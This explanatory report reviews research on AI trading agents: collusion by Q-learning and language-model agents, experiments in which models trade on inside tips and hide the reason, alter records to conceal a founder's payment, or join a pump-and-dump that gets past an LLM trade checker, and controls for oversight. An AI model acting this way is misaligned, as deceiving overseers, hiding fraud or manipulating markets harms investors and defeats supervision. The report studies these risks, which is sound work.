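Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning programs in this position. In each round, the programs trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. There are two programs in the main version, and both know exactly what the asset will pay. They trade alongside three other participants:

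- Noise traders buy and sell at random. The typical size of their combined order is $\sigma_u$.
- Inattentive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. The number $\xi$ measures how strongly they respond to the price.
- A market maker sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and the gap between the price and the asset's value.

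A program that orders $x$ units of an asset worth $v$ at a price $p$ earns $\pi = (v-p)x$, where a negative $x$ is a sale. When $\xi$ is high, the inattentive investors absorb nearly all the orders, and each unit ordered moves the price by about $1/\xi$. The programs then face almost the same choice as the two traders in the worked example.

### The learning rule

Each program uses Q-learning, the same method as in the mutual-fund simulation described earlier. It stores its estimates in a table, with one entry for every combination of a situation and an order. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

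$$Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,x_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,x_t) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \rho \max_{x'} Q_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1},x')\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $s_t$ is the situation in round $t$: the value of the current asset, and the previous round's price and value.
- $x_t$ is the order that the program placed.
- $Q(s_t,x_t)$ is the estimated profit, now and in later rounds, from placing that order in that situation. The labels "old" and "new" mean before and after the update.
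- $\pi_t$ is the profit from the round that has just ended.
- $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation, $x'$ is any order available in it, and $\max$ selects the highest estimate among those orders.
- $\rho$ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. Dou and colleagues set it to 0.95.
- $\alpha$ is how far the latest result moves the estimate. They set it to 0.01.

Suppose an entry is 1,000, the program earns 70, and the best entry in the next situation is also 1,000. The latest result is worth $70 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}020$, so the entry rises to 1,000.2.

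A program usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. At first every order is random, and the chance of a random order halves about every 14 million rounds. The rule doesn't mention the other program or indicate that it exists.

### Restraint that prices enforce

With little noise and many inattentive investors, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, they averaged about 0.75. In the worked example, a score of 0.75 would mean a profit of about $1,215 each.

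Dou and colleagues then tested what kept the orders small. They added unexpected noise orders that pushed the price against the programs. A push equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. After pushes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount for all three sizes, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after that. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it gained in that round, but both programs earned less than usual in the next.

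In the most convincing test, the programs could no longer see the previous price. Their extra profit disappeared, so they must have been using that price to keep their trading restrained.

Two trading programs that each use only a table of numbers can learn to collude through trial and error. Early in training, large orders do well because the other program is often trading at random. As random orders become rarer, both programs place large orders, and their profits fall. After moderate price moves, the estimates for large orders gradually drop below those for small ones. Small orders then produce another moderate price move, which leads to more small orders. After a big price move, however, a large order still has the highest estimate. This works like a threat of punishment, although neither program reasons about the other.

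### Restraint that comes from bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, the last price reveals little about the other program's order, so this kind of enforcement can't work. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, because they learned too little about large orders.

In the worked example, suppose noise traders happen to buy 400 shares and raise the price by another $4. Two traders who each bought 333 shares would lose $222 each, while two who each bought 250 would still make $250 each. Large orders therefore have more volatile results, which leads to something like the hot stove effect described earlier. After a large loss, a program rarely tries the order again, but after a lucky gain, it repeats the order until later results correct its estimate. Over time, it abandons large orders that would have been profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*.

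As before, forcing one program to trade more raised its profit for that round, but this time the other program did not respond. Each program could have earned more by competing, but it wrongly estimated that smaller orders would earn more.

| | Low noise ($\sigma_u = 0.1$) | High noise ($\sigma_u = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a larger order | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more noise on collusion | Weaker | Stronger |
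| Effect of valuing the future more | Stronger collusion | Almost none |
| Average profit per program | About 54 | About 54 |
| Inattentive investors' loss | About 108 | About 88 |
| Noise traders' loss | About 0 | About 20 |

Both columns use a high $\xi$ of 500. When $\xi$ was low, only over-pruning occurred, whatever the level of noise. At low $\xi$, the market maker has more reason to work out the asset's value, so informed traders must be cautious even when they compete. Prices also then reveal too little about their orders for enforcement to work.

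### The cost to everyone else

Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the programs' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's holdings change when noise traders place a larger order. More collusion lowered both measures and increased pricing errors, however the collusion arose.

The model's formulas give rough estimates of these effects in the low-noise market. If both programs simply place smaller orders, a profit score of 0.75 corresponds to orders one-eighth below the competitive size, or 292 shares instead of 333 in the worked example. Informativeness would be about 23% lower, liquidity about 30% lower, and the pricing error 25% larger. The loss of liquidity is less serious than it sounds, because the market maker holds almost nothing in this version of the market.

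These losses are separate from the effect Shimao studied, in which investors still compete but better analysis of public records leads them to rely less on private clues.

### From private signals to public data

The programs trade on *private signals*, because they have access to the asset's value and the market maker doesn't. But Dou and colleagues also count predictions that a firm extracts from public data with machine learning or language models as private signals. A forecast based on a public earnings report could therefore count if few other traders can make it.

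In the earlier example of a small company whose price was 1% too low, two competing agents earned $102 each. If they split the order that a single agent would place, they would earn about $118 each. However, they would need to trade in the same markets often enough for punishment to matter. Thousands of other people may also have read the same report and could trade on it too.

Collusion would also be harder to enforce between agents that trade on news. The programs have identical, perfect signals, and they learn the asset's true value after every round. Two agents that read an earnings report may disagree about it, and they don't learn the true value the next day. If the price rises further than one agent expected, the other might be defecting or might just have a higher forecast.

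Over-pruning seems more likely to carry over to real markets, because it doesn't require traders to detect each other's orders and because returns on shares are very noisy. The simulated programs turn a signal into an order, so the closest real equivalent would be a professional firm that uses one model to read news and a reinforcement-learning trader to choose order sizes.

The typical agentic account at Robinhood is too small to move the price of a large company's shares, so neither its owner nor anyone else gains if it trades less aggressively.

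### Would it happen outside a simulation?

The simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between three and a half years and roughly 8,500 years. In slides with the same title as the paper, Yang (2025) asked whether traders train programs for that long and have enough data to do so.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms can train their programs in simulated markets, which is common practice, and then use them in real ones. That addresses the time needed for learning, but the two programs in the main experiments learned together, while real competitors would train separately, each against its own guess about the others. A program that learned restraint from a simulated rival might then face a real one that had learned to behave differently.

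Conditions in real markets also change, as Yang pointed out, while the simulation's rules stay fixed. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) describes the related difficulty that each program, as it learns, changes the market the others are learning about. This could prevent collusion, but it might also make markets work worse in other ways.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such experiments are quite credible because AI agents, unlike people, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. A Q-table indeed can't behave differently because someone is watching, but Goldstein's argument doesn't address the objection that a real market would differ from the laboratory one.

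Critics can also object that Q-learning is very simple. Dou and colleagues deliberately gave the programs little information, and they report that adding past orders or a longer price history strengthened price-enforced collusion. Their results also held when the market maker used Q-learning. In other checks, they varied the learning settings, gave the programs different settings from each other, and let the programs choose how quickly to learn.

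This objection applies more strongly to over-pruning. After each round, a smarter program could calculate what every other order it might have placed would have earned, and update its estimates for those orders too. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that this removed the bias. Dou and colleagues say such methods need an accurate model of the market, which traders may not have. A trading firm can probably estimate its own price impact well enough to correct some of the bias, but nobody has shown how much.

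In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argued that no trader would want a better algorithm, because rivals would then upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This is not very persuasive, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. The argument also depends on firms already showing the restraint it is meant to explain.

Collusion also generally weakened, and prices became more accurate, when Dou and colleagues increased the number of traders from two to nine. The worked example shows why. With ten traders, a defector gains $506 in one round and then loses $167 in each round of competition, so the punishment has to last four rounds instead of two to outweigh the gain.

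Tran and Yu's simulations support the over-pruning result. In a similar trading market, Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from competitive order sizes to a cartel's, but when the researchers forced one program to trade more, the others did not react. Programs that considered only the current round limited their orders even more, so the threat of punishment can't have been the reason. With less noise, the programs did react, but too weakly to make defection unprofitable. One possible reason is that Tran and Yu's basic market has no inattentive investors, and in theory enforcement through prices depends on them.

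### Language models that set prices

The first evidence on collusion between language models came from product pricing rather than trading. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

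The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, and the firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales, and led to lower prices. When asked, agents with the first prompt also knew that lower prices bring more sales, so the wording must have affected how they used that knowledge.

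Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, which showed that its written plans influenced its decisions. Such influence is often hard to establish for a language model.

Fish and colleagues report that the results still held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Tran and Yu also tested GPT-5.2 with a version of the same method and found less collusion. Only two of their eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profits were not clearly above the competitive level. Their sessions were shorter, which might explain part of the difference.

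Of the nine pricing models Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut without being told to, matching a 10% cut almost exactly. Many of the others wrote about price wars but never started one.

Other studies suggest that this kind of collusion depends heavily on how people set up the agents:

- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high, while mixing different kinds of agents weakened collusion. Pairing a large model with a small one did not help, because the small one could follow the large one's price. Agents also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion.
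- *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used an automated process to improve agents' prompts. The resulting agents discovered stable ways to collude, and these also worked in markets they hadn't seen before. An owner who tunes a prompt only for profit could get the same result by accident.

### Language models that trade

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied a setting closer to a stock market, where buyers and sellers both post offers. According to the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other. The amount of collusion also varied between models and changed when the agents received instructions about urgency or oversight. Collusion through messages is a more familiar problem because the messages are evidence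 of the collusion.

Tran and Yu provide the most direct evidence on whether agents collude when they trade without exchanging messages. Ten language models, including GPT-5.5, traded in a market where they knew the asset's value. The researchers copied the market partway through a session, forced one agent in the copy to trade more, and compared the other agent's next orders in the two versions. No model punished the larger order unless its prompt told it to, and the agents' profits were at or below the competitive level. Models told to punish did so, which shows that the test could detect punishment.

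Some agents chose order sizes badly, which made them look as if they were colluding. Suppose that in the worked example each share moves the price by half a cent instead of 1 cent. Competing traders should now buy 667 shares each, and cartel members should buy 500 each. An agent that still buys 333 looks more restrained than a cartel member, but it just hasn't adjusted to the more liquid market. Several models without extended reasoning made this kind of mistake, while GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level in both thin and liquid markets.

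In another experiment, Tran and Yu let traders that ran on the small model Qwen3-8B send one message per round. The traders proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but none threatened to punish a defector or responded when one appeared.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. One model learned to set its order exactly equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In one version of the market, this strategy happened to earn as much as a cartel would, even though the model ignored its rival and placed the same orders when it traded alone.

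When the models set prices, what they learned depended on the rival they trained against. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but it never punished a price cut. A model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of either model could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only copies of the second model could make a price cut unprofitable, and they did so in four of nine training runs. An observer could not have told the two models apart from their prices or profits.

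These trained models were tiny by current standards, and Tran and Yu warn that their results don't show that deployed trading systems are safe. A newer model with a long memory might detect that it keeps meeting the same competitor and infer the value of restraint. Or it might compete harder because it can calculate the best order.

Goldstein's group studied reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. He presented the findings at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal. He also described a follow-up in which programs that could plan ahead learned to manipulate the market by inflating a price together and then selling. The abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* calls such planning the core technology behind agentic AI. However, language-model agents plan in a very different way, so they may not learn the same strategy.

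### Collusion without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain competition, including in financial markets. Rivals generally don't break it if they compete less aggressively only because they expect each other to react. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcement looks for communication or shared intent because people usually find it hard to sustain collusion without talking.

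An older case shows how useful such evidence can be. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Two years later, the US Justice Department brought a case against 24 firms, and its evidence included recorded phone calls in which traders pressured others to keep to the practice. Two Q-learning programs would make no such calls, and their owners might not know that the programs were holding back from competing with each other.

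Over-pruning fits the legal idea of collusion even less well, because the programs neither communicate nor respond to each other. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading differently. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count under the stricter definition used in earlier research on pricing. Brown has a good point about the word "collusion", but the people on the other side of the trades lose money whatever the behavior is called.

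Regulators could drop the requirement for an agreement and look for unusually high profits or small orders. But a trader who buys 250 shares instead of 333 may simply be cautious or short of money, and nobody has a legal duty to trade as aggressively as possible. High profits are ambiguous too, since Tran and Yu found that agents could earn the same profits whether or not they enforced high prices.

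Prosecutors might find a case more familiar if it involves a shared supplier. If several firms knowingly use one company's software to avoid competing, their contracts with it may help prove a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier. Dou and colleagues used the same algorithm with the same settings for all the programs in their main experiments. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and compared traders' use of similar underlying models to a hub. But firms don't form an agreement just by independently choosing the same popular language model.

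An owner's instructions could also be evidence. A prompt like "don't undercut our rivals" would make a case much easier to prosecute than one like "maximise long-run profit", yet Fish and colleagues found that the second kind was enough to keep prices high. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what the department expects of a company's compliance programme, and prosecutors would still need to prove an agreement.

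Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to protect competition and market efficiency as well as stability. Even a regulator with clear authority to act would need to know why the traders were holding back. Limiting programs' memory might disrupt restraint that depends on past prices, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

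## Will an agent break market rules to reach its goal?

In simulations, some agents have broken market rules, both with and without instructions to do so. Reinforcement-learning traders have found ways to manipulate prices while simply seeking profit, and language models have traded on inside tips and helped users hide fraud. But language models differ widely, and some refused every time. None of the studies reports a confirmed case in a real market.

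### Where lawful trading ends

An agent that trades on a published earnings report is acting lawfully, even if it reacts before most people have read it. Three invented examples show how an agent could cross the line:

- An agent with access to its owner's work email learns that her employer is about to buy a rival, and it buys the rival's shares before the announcement. This is trading on inside information.
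- An agent buys shares in a tiny company, posts online that the company has won a large contract that doesn't exist, and sells to people who believe the post. This is a *pump-and-dump*.
- An agent that wants to sell 100 shares places an order to buy 5,000 at a slightly lower price, which it plans to cancel. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The agent sells its 100 shares and cancels the large order. This is *spoofing*.

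US law has treated pump-and-dumps as fraud since at least 1934, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, as Byrd notes in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025). Spoofing means placing orders with no intent to trade, which is hard to identify because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. It is unclear how to apply a test of intent to a program that has merely learned that placing and cancelling orders is profitable.

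### When the owner asks for misconduct

A model may refuse a direct request to break market rules. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design a spoofing strategy that would escape surveillance in a simulated market. The model refused all 240 times and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers tried only one prompt, so other wordings or models might give different results.

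Models may be more willing to break rules when the misconduct looks like routine office work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested 13 models in a simulation where a founder is closing his company and paying back its investors. He asks the agent to tidy up the records, which include a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records in a way that could hide evidence against him in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

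Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models fail, so these rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. The test is good evidence that some capable models will help a user commit financial fraud, but it involved no trading, so it is only indirect evidence that they would manipulate a market.

### A scheme spread over several agents

*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a market: a virtual crypto exchange for ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade Bitcoin, Ether and Solana at replayed historical prices, send each other public and private messages, and launch their own tokens. The agents' trades set the prices of the new tokens.

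Each agent had a role and a starting balance. A "whale" and a market maker had $500,000 each; an arbitrageur, an insider, a short seller and a "liquidation hunter" had $50,000 each; a promoter had $20,000; and three retail traders had $10,000 each. The whale was prompted to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract retail buyers and plan an exit. The retail traders were prompted to rely on confident social media posts and rising prices.

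Because the prompts assigned the agents roles in a price-manipulation scheme, the study tests how well a safeguard copes with agents that are trying to manipulate a market, not how often an agent would choose to join such a scheme. In four of the eight runs, a second language model checked each trading request and could allow it, flag it or block it. Flagged requests still went to the exchange. The checker labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious but blocked only 503 of them, or 17.5%.

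| Suspected behaviour | Requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) | 745 | 4.0% |
| Exploiting a token's thin liquidity | 509 | 27.1% |
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 45.8% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 12.8% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0% |
| Front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order) | 14 | 0% |

The same checker assigned both the labels and the verdicts, so these figures don't show how many requests were actually manipulative or how many manipulative requests the checker missed.

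One token, MOON, shows how a scheme got past it. Each round of the simulation represented an hour:

- In round 1, the whale launched MOON, kept about 35 million tokens and privately asked the promoter to create "community momentum".
- In round 2, the promoter bought some MOON, told everyone that the price could rise three to five times, and privately planned to sell in round 5. A retail trader bought $4,000 worth and cited the promoter's analysis.
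- In round 3, the whale and the promoter tried to sell. The checker blocked both requests, but both agents announced that they had sold.
- In rounds 49 to 52, the whale made four more attempts to sell, and the checker blocked each one.
- In round 53, the whale tried again. This time the checker only flagged the request, and by the end of the round the whale had no MOON left.

The logs don't link the whale's final balance to a particular request, but a sale is the obvious explanation.

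The checker had too little information to detect the scheme. For each request, it received the agent's name, notes and up to five of the agent's earlier messages. It did not receive other agents' messages, and it could not stop a message. A launch, an enthusiastic post and a purchase can each be innocent, and only someone who could read the whale's and the promoter's messages together could see the plan. Each verdict also applied to a single request, so the earlier blocks did not apply to the whale's final attempt.

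Blocking may still have limited the damage. When crypto prices were rising, the whale gained 8.5% and 5.2% in the two runs with a checker, and 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without one. Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause because there were only two runs of each type. MOON also had no clear victim. The retail trader sold half its tokens in round 3 and ended that round with $9,130 in cash, slightly more than the $8,990 it had before buying.

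The study is only weak evidence that others can draw an honest agent into a scheme, because even the followers were told to be easily persuaded.

### Trading on a colleague's tip

Tests with inside tips better show how agents behave when no one tells them to misbehave. In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showed that a model acting as a trader could trade on an inside tip and then hide its reason for the trade (Fortune, 2023). Researchers have since tested newer models in the same scenario, in which a colleague tells the agent about a coming merger and the agent has to decide whether to buy.

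In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test with seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. No prompt told the agents to use the tip. They traded on it in 35.4% of runs when they worked alone and in 68.2% when three agents shared the job. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade and the third decided. These averages include runs in which the instructions put profit first or the firm was under severe pressure, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary conditions.

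*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested seven models on 36 versions of the scenario that differed only in details such as names, phrasing and punctuation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. Models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families sometimes did, and their rates varied widely between versions. Three models went from 0% in one version to at least 70% in another. According to Aithos, the foundation that ran the tests, Llama 3.3 broke the rule 43% of the time when its fictional employer was called Meridian Partners and 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

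The wording of the original researchers' published prompt may itself cause some failures. In a follow-up by the same foundation, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, Llama 3.3 broke the rule more than 85% of the time with the published prompt and about 1% of the time with much shorter versions. This may be because the model's training data included the published scenario and descriptions of the misconduct. Onyame and colleagues used the same scenario with models from the same family, so the exact rates in their study are doubtful. The gap between single agents and teams is more credible, since both faced the same scenario.

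Critics also question whether such tests reveal a model's own intentions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that GPT-4 was continuing a story in which it played an investment manager, and that this does not prove the model had formed a deceptive goal of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise asks whether such role-play should count as deception. The question matters a great deal to researchers who want to detect scheming but less to a broker, because an agent that plays a dishonest trader with a real account still places real orders.

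The published evidence on the latest models is more general. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports low rates of covert deception in GPT-5.4 in March 2026 but does not describe a trading test.

### Manipulation that nobody suggested

The best evidence that agents can discover manipulation unprompted comes from reinforcement learning. In Byrd's experiment, a program learned to control two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the tone, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of a social media post written by a small Llama language model. The program received a score based only on changes in its portfolio's value and had no information about what either number meant.

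A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and bought or sold accordingly. Both programs traded in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for shares of eight companies and one fund. The learning program's average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, when its posts reached the second trader. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit.

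The $270 gain could easily be luck. Profits varied so much that, if the 180 trials in each version were independent, the gain would have a standard error of about $200. Comparing trials from the same day might give a clearer answer. The second trader's average loss also grew by only about $2.50, so nearly all of the extra profit would have had to come from the replayed historical orders, which can't react when someone moves the price.

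Other simulations have found similar results. Byrd reported in 2022 that a learning trader could discover spoofing by accident when other traders watched the list of waiting orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, describes what is probably the same experiment and reports that the program needed only a profit goal and the ability to place and cancel orders. Goldstein's programs learned to inflate a price together and then sell.

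A program can also manipulate a price through ordinary buying and selling. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows that a learning program can find such strategies in a model where an order's effect on the price is not proportional to its size. In a made-up example, each order permanently moves the price by 1 cent times the square root of the number of shares. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $1 and pays about 50 cents above the starting price on average. Selling all 100 at once lowers the price by only 10 cents, so the trader makes about $40 without knowing anything about the company. Such easy profits are rare in real markets because trading costs money and an order's effect on the price partly fades.

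Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that a reinforcement-learning trader will learn to manipulate the market if doing so is profitable in training and nothing penalises it. They do not show how often manipulation would be profitable against real traders, who may learn to ignore misleading posts and orders.

There is much less evidence that language-model agents do this. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 lawful tasks, such as buying a set number of shares cheaply, in 1,680 simulated sessions. The only suspicious pattern their software detected was an agent trading with itself. When Sonnet's task was to keep offering to buy and sell, it did so in 10 of 30 sessions with no controls and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder about conduct in its prompt. Self-trades can make a market look busier than it is, but in these cases a new order simply matched one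 the agent had left open. The sessions lasted only 12 minutes, and the agents could not post messages.

### Experts that cheat their customers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that language models readily exploit customers who know less than they do. GPT-5.1 agents played experts and customers in a market like car repair. Each customer had a small or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 units and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A customer gained 10 units if the treatment fixed the problem.

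In the version with no protection for customers, experts with no stated goal charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an expert would earn 2 by treating a serious problem honestly. An expert who gave the cheap treatment but charged for the expensive one would earn 6, and the customer would lose 8. Experts with no stated goal planned to cheat this way every time, and so did experts told to maximise their own payoff. Instructions to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff of both sides, nearly eliminated this cheating.

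Fraud remained common among the first two groups over 16 rounds, even when customers could recognise an expert who had treated them badly. Customers mostly looked for low prices instead of working out which expert had a reason to cheat.

However, the agents broke no rules of the game. Their prompts said that experts had no legal obligation to solve the problem, and asked them to find a strategy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether agents will exploit an advantage than about whether they will break the law.

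Experts cheated whether or not their prompt told them to maximise profit, so an owner who removes a profit-only goal may not stop a trading agent from cheating if it can infer that goal from the task. Stating a concern for others in the prompt worked much better, but experts who maximised the total payoff lost money on average, so few owners would want that exact instruction. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* also reports that goals in a model's instructions strongly influence how deceptive it is. Byrd's program had no such instructions to change, so making it honest would require a different score, such as one that subtracts a penalty for misleading posts.

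### Why real cases could be hard to confirm

All of these experiments took place in simulations, so the lack of a confirmed case in them is little evidence about whether agents have already broken the rules in real markets. An investigator who looked only at an agent's orders might be unable to tell whether its owner had asked for the misconduct, another trader had drawn the agent in, or the agent had found the strategy itself. The owner's instructions and the agent's messages could help distinguish these explanations, but a reinforcement-learning trader might leave only its orders and a large set of numbers.

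An agent also doesn't need much money to manipulate a price. Mark Jakob, whose fake press release made Emulex's share price collapse, had bet against only 3,000 shares. An agent with a small account could therefore do far more harm if it can publish claims as well as trade.

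## Which behaviours need oversight, and what controls exist?

The behaviours that most need oversight are the ones a supervisor would miss by checking one order at a time. An agent can ruin its owner through a series of lawful orders. Hundreds of agents can crash a share's price even if each has a sensible reason to sell, and traders can collude or manipulate a price without anyone intending it. Software that blocks dangerous orders is a good defence against a single faulty agent if someone has connected it properly. Controls on groups of agents and on unintended misconduct are much less developed.

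### Matching controls to behaviours

| Why supervisors miss it | Behaviour | Control that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One badly configured agent does the harm through permitted orders | Using five times leverage on an asset that typically moves 9% a day | A leverage limit that tightens as volatility rises |
| | Repeating a faulty order hundreds of times | Limits on order rate and total position, then a kill switch |
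| The harm is visible only across many agents | Selling on the same false report | An automatic halt for agents, backed by exchange pauses |
| | Crowding into one small company's shares | Records of which orders came from agents, and from which model |
| Nobody can prove intent | Holding back from competing | Tests before use in which one trader is made to defect |
| | Learning to manipulate a price | Surveillance based on the effect of orders, and a penalty in training |
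| | Trading on a tip found in the owner's email | Restrictions on what the agent can read, and logs of what it read |

The evidence for matching these controls to these behaviours is uneven. Simulations support hard limits, automatic halts and forced-defection tests. Nobody has shown that better records would prevent crowding, though a regulator could hardly detect it without them.

Restricting an agent's access to inside information is safer than telling the agent not to use it, because an agent that can't open its owner's work email can't find a tip there. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, recommended this approach in its June draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board advises firms to give each agent the minimum access it needs and to watch for agents that query databases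 unrelated to their task.

### Why people can't approve every trade

If 400 agents each decide once every four minutes, they make 100 decisions a minute. A person who takes 30 seconds to review a decision can handle two a minute, so reviewing all 100 would take 50 people.

Reviewers don't need to approve decisions to wait, so they have less to do on a quiet day. Agents in DXRG's first fleet traded on 2.8% to 16.8% of their turns, depending on their settings. At those rates, 400 agents would send about 3 to 17 orders a minute, and nine reviewers could keep up. But after an alarming headline, nearly all the agents might try to sell within four minutes. The nine reviewers would need about 22 minutes to work through 400 requests, and the price could be very different by then.

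Each retail owner would review only their own agent, which might send between 3 and 16 orders in a trading day. An attentive owner could manage that, but would have to be available at any moment and would not know that thousands of other people were approving the same sale.

Reviewers also stop paying attention when the software is usually right. The FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and suggests requiring approval only for transactions above a certain value. If 5% of orders were that large, the 400 agents would generate at most about five approval requests a minute. The threshold would protect individual accounts from big mistakes but do little to prevent a crash caused by hundreds of small sales.

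### Instructions and hard limits

The first layer of control is the model's instructions. They are easy to write and can cover things that numerical limits can't, such as "don't act on a report of fraud until the company or a regulator confirms it". But a model may fail to apply them. DXRG's agents, for example, stated how close they were to liquidation and still chose the same position sizes. An owner should therefore not rely on an instruction to prevent a ruinous loss.

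The next layer of control is a set of hard limits, enforced by ordinary code that checks each order before it leaves the broker. The code rejects any order that is too large, too far from the market price, or likely to take the account past a cap on positions or losses. If the agent in the earlier earnings example had tried to buy 20,000 shares at $51.60 instead of 200, a $15,000 cap on order value would have rejected the $1.03 million order, but it would still have allowed an order for the wrong company worth less than $15,000.

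A fixed cap on leverage can also miss most of the danger. One alternative is to set the maximum leverage $L$ according to how much the asset moves:

$$L = \frac{m}{k\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the asset's daily volatility, and $m$ is the largest share of the stake that the owner is willing to lose if the price moves by $k$ standard deviations in a day. With $m$ at 50% and $k$ at 3, the leverage limit would be about 11 times for the least volatile group of assets in DXRG's second fleet and about 1.9 times for the most volatile. The agents' usual five times leverage would be within the first limit but more than twice the second.

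Limits on single orders don't stop an agent from sending many small ones, so the software also has to limit total positions and orders per minute. The agent must not be able to change these limits. If it has its owner's password and can raise its own cap, the cap works only if the agent follows it, like any other instruction.

It is harder to decide what should happen once an agent reaches its loss limit. Blocking every order leaves a leveraged position open, while selling everything at once can deepen a crash, as stop-losses did in simulations. A reasonable compromise might be to block new positions and let the owner reduce existing ones gradually.

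### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, but one that a person must trigger may act too late. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

According to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, Knight had written new code for the eight servers that routed customers' orders, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

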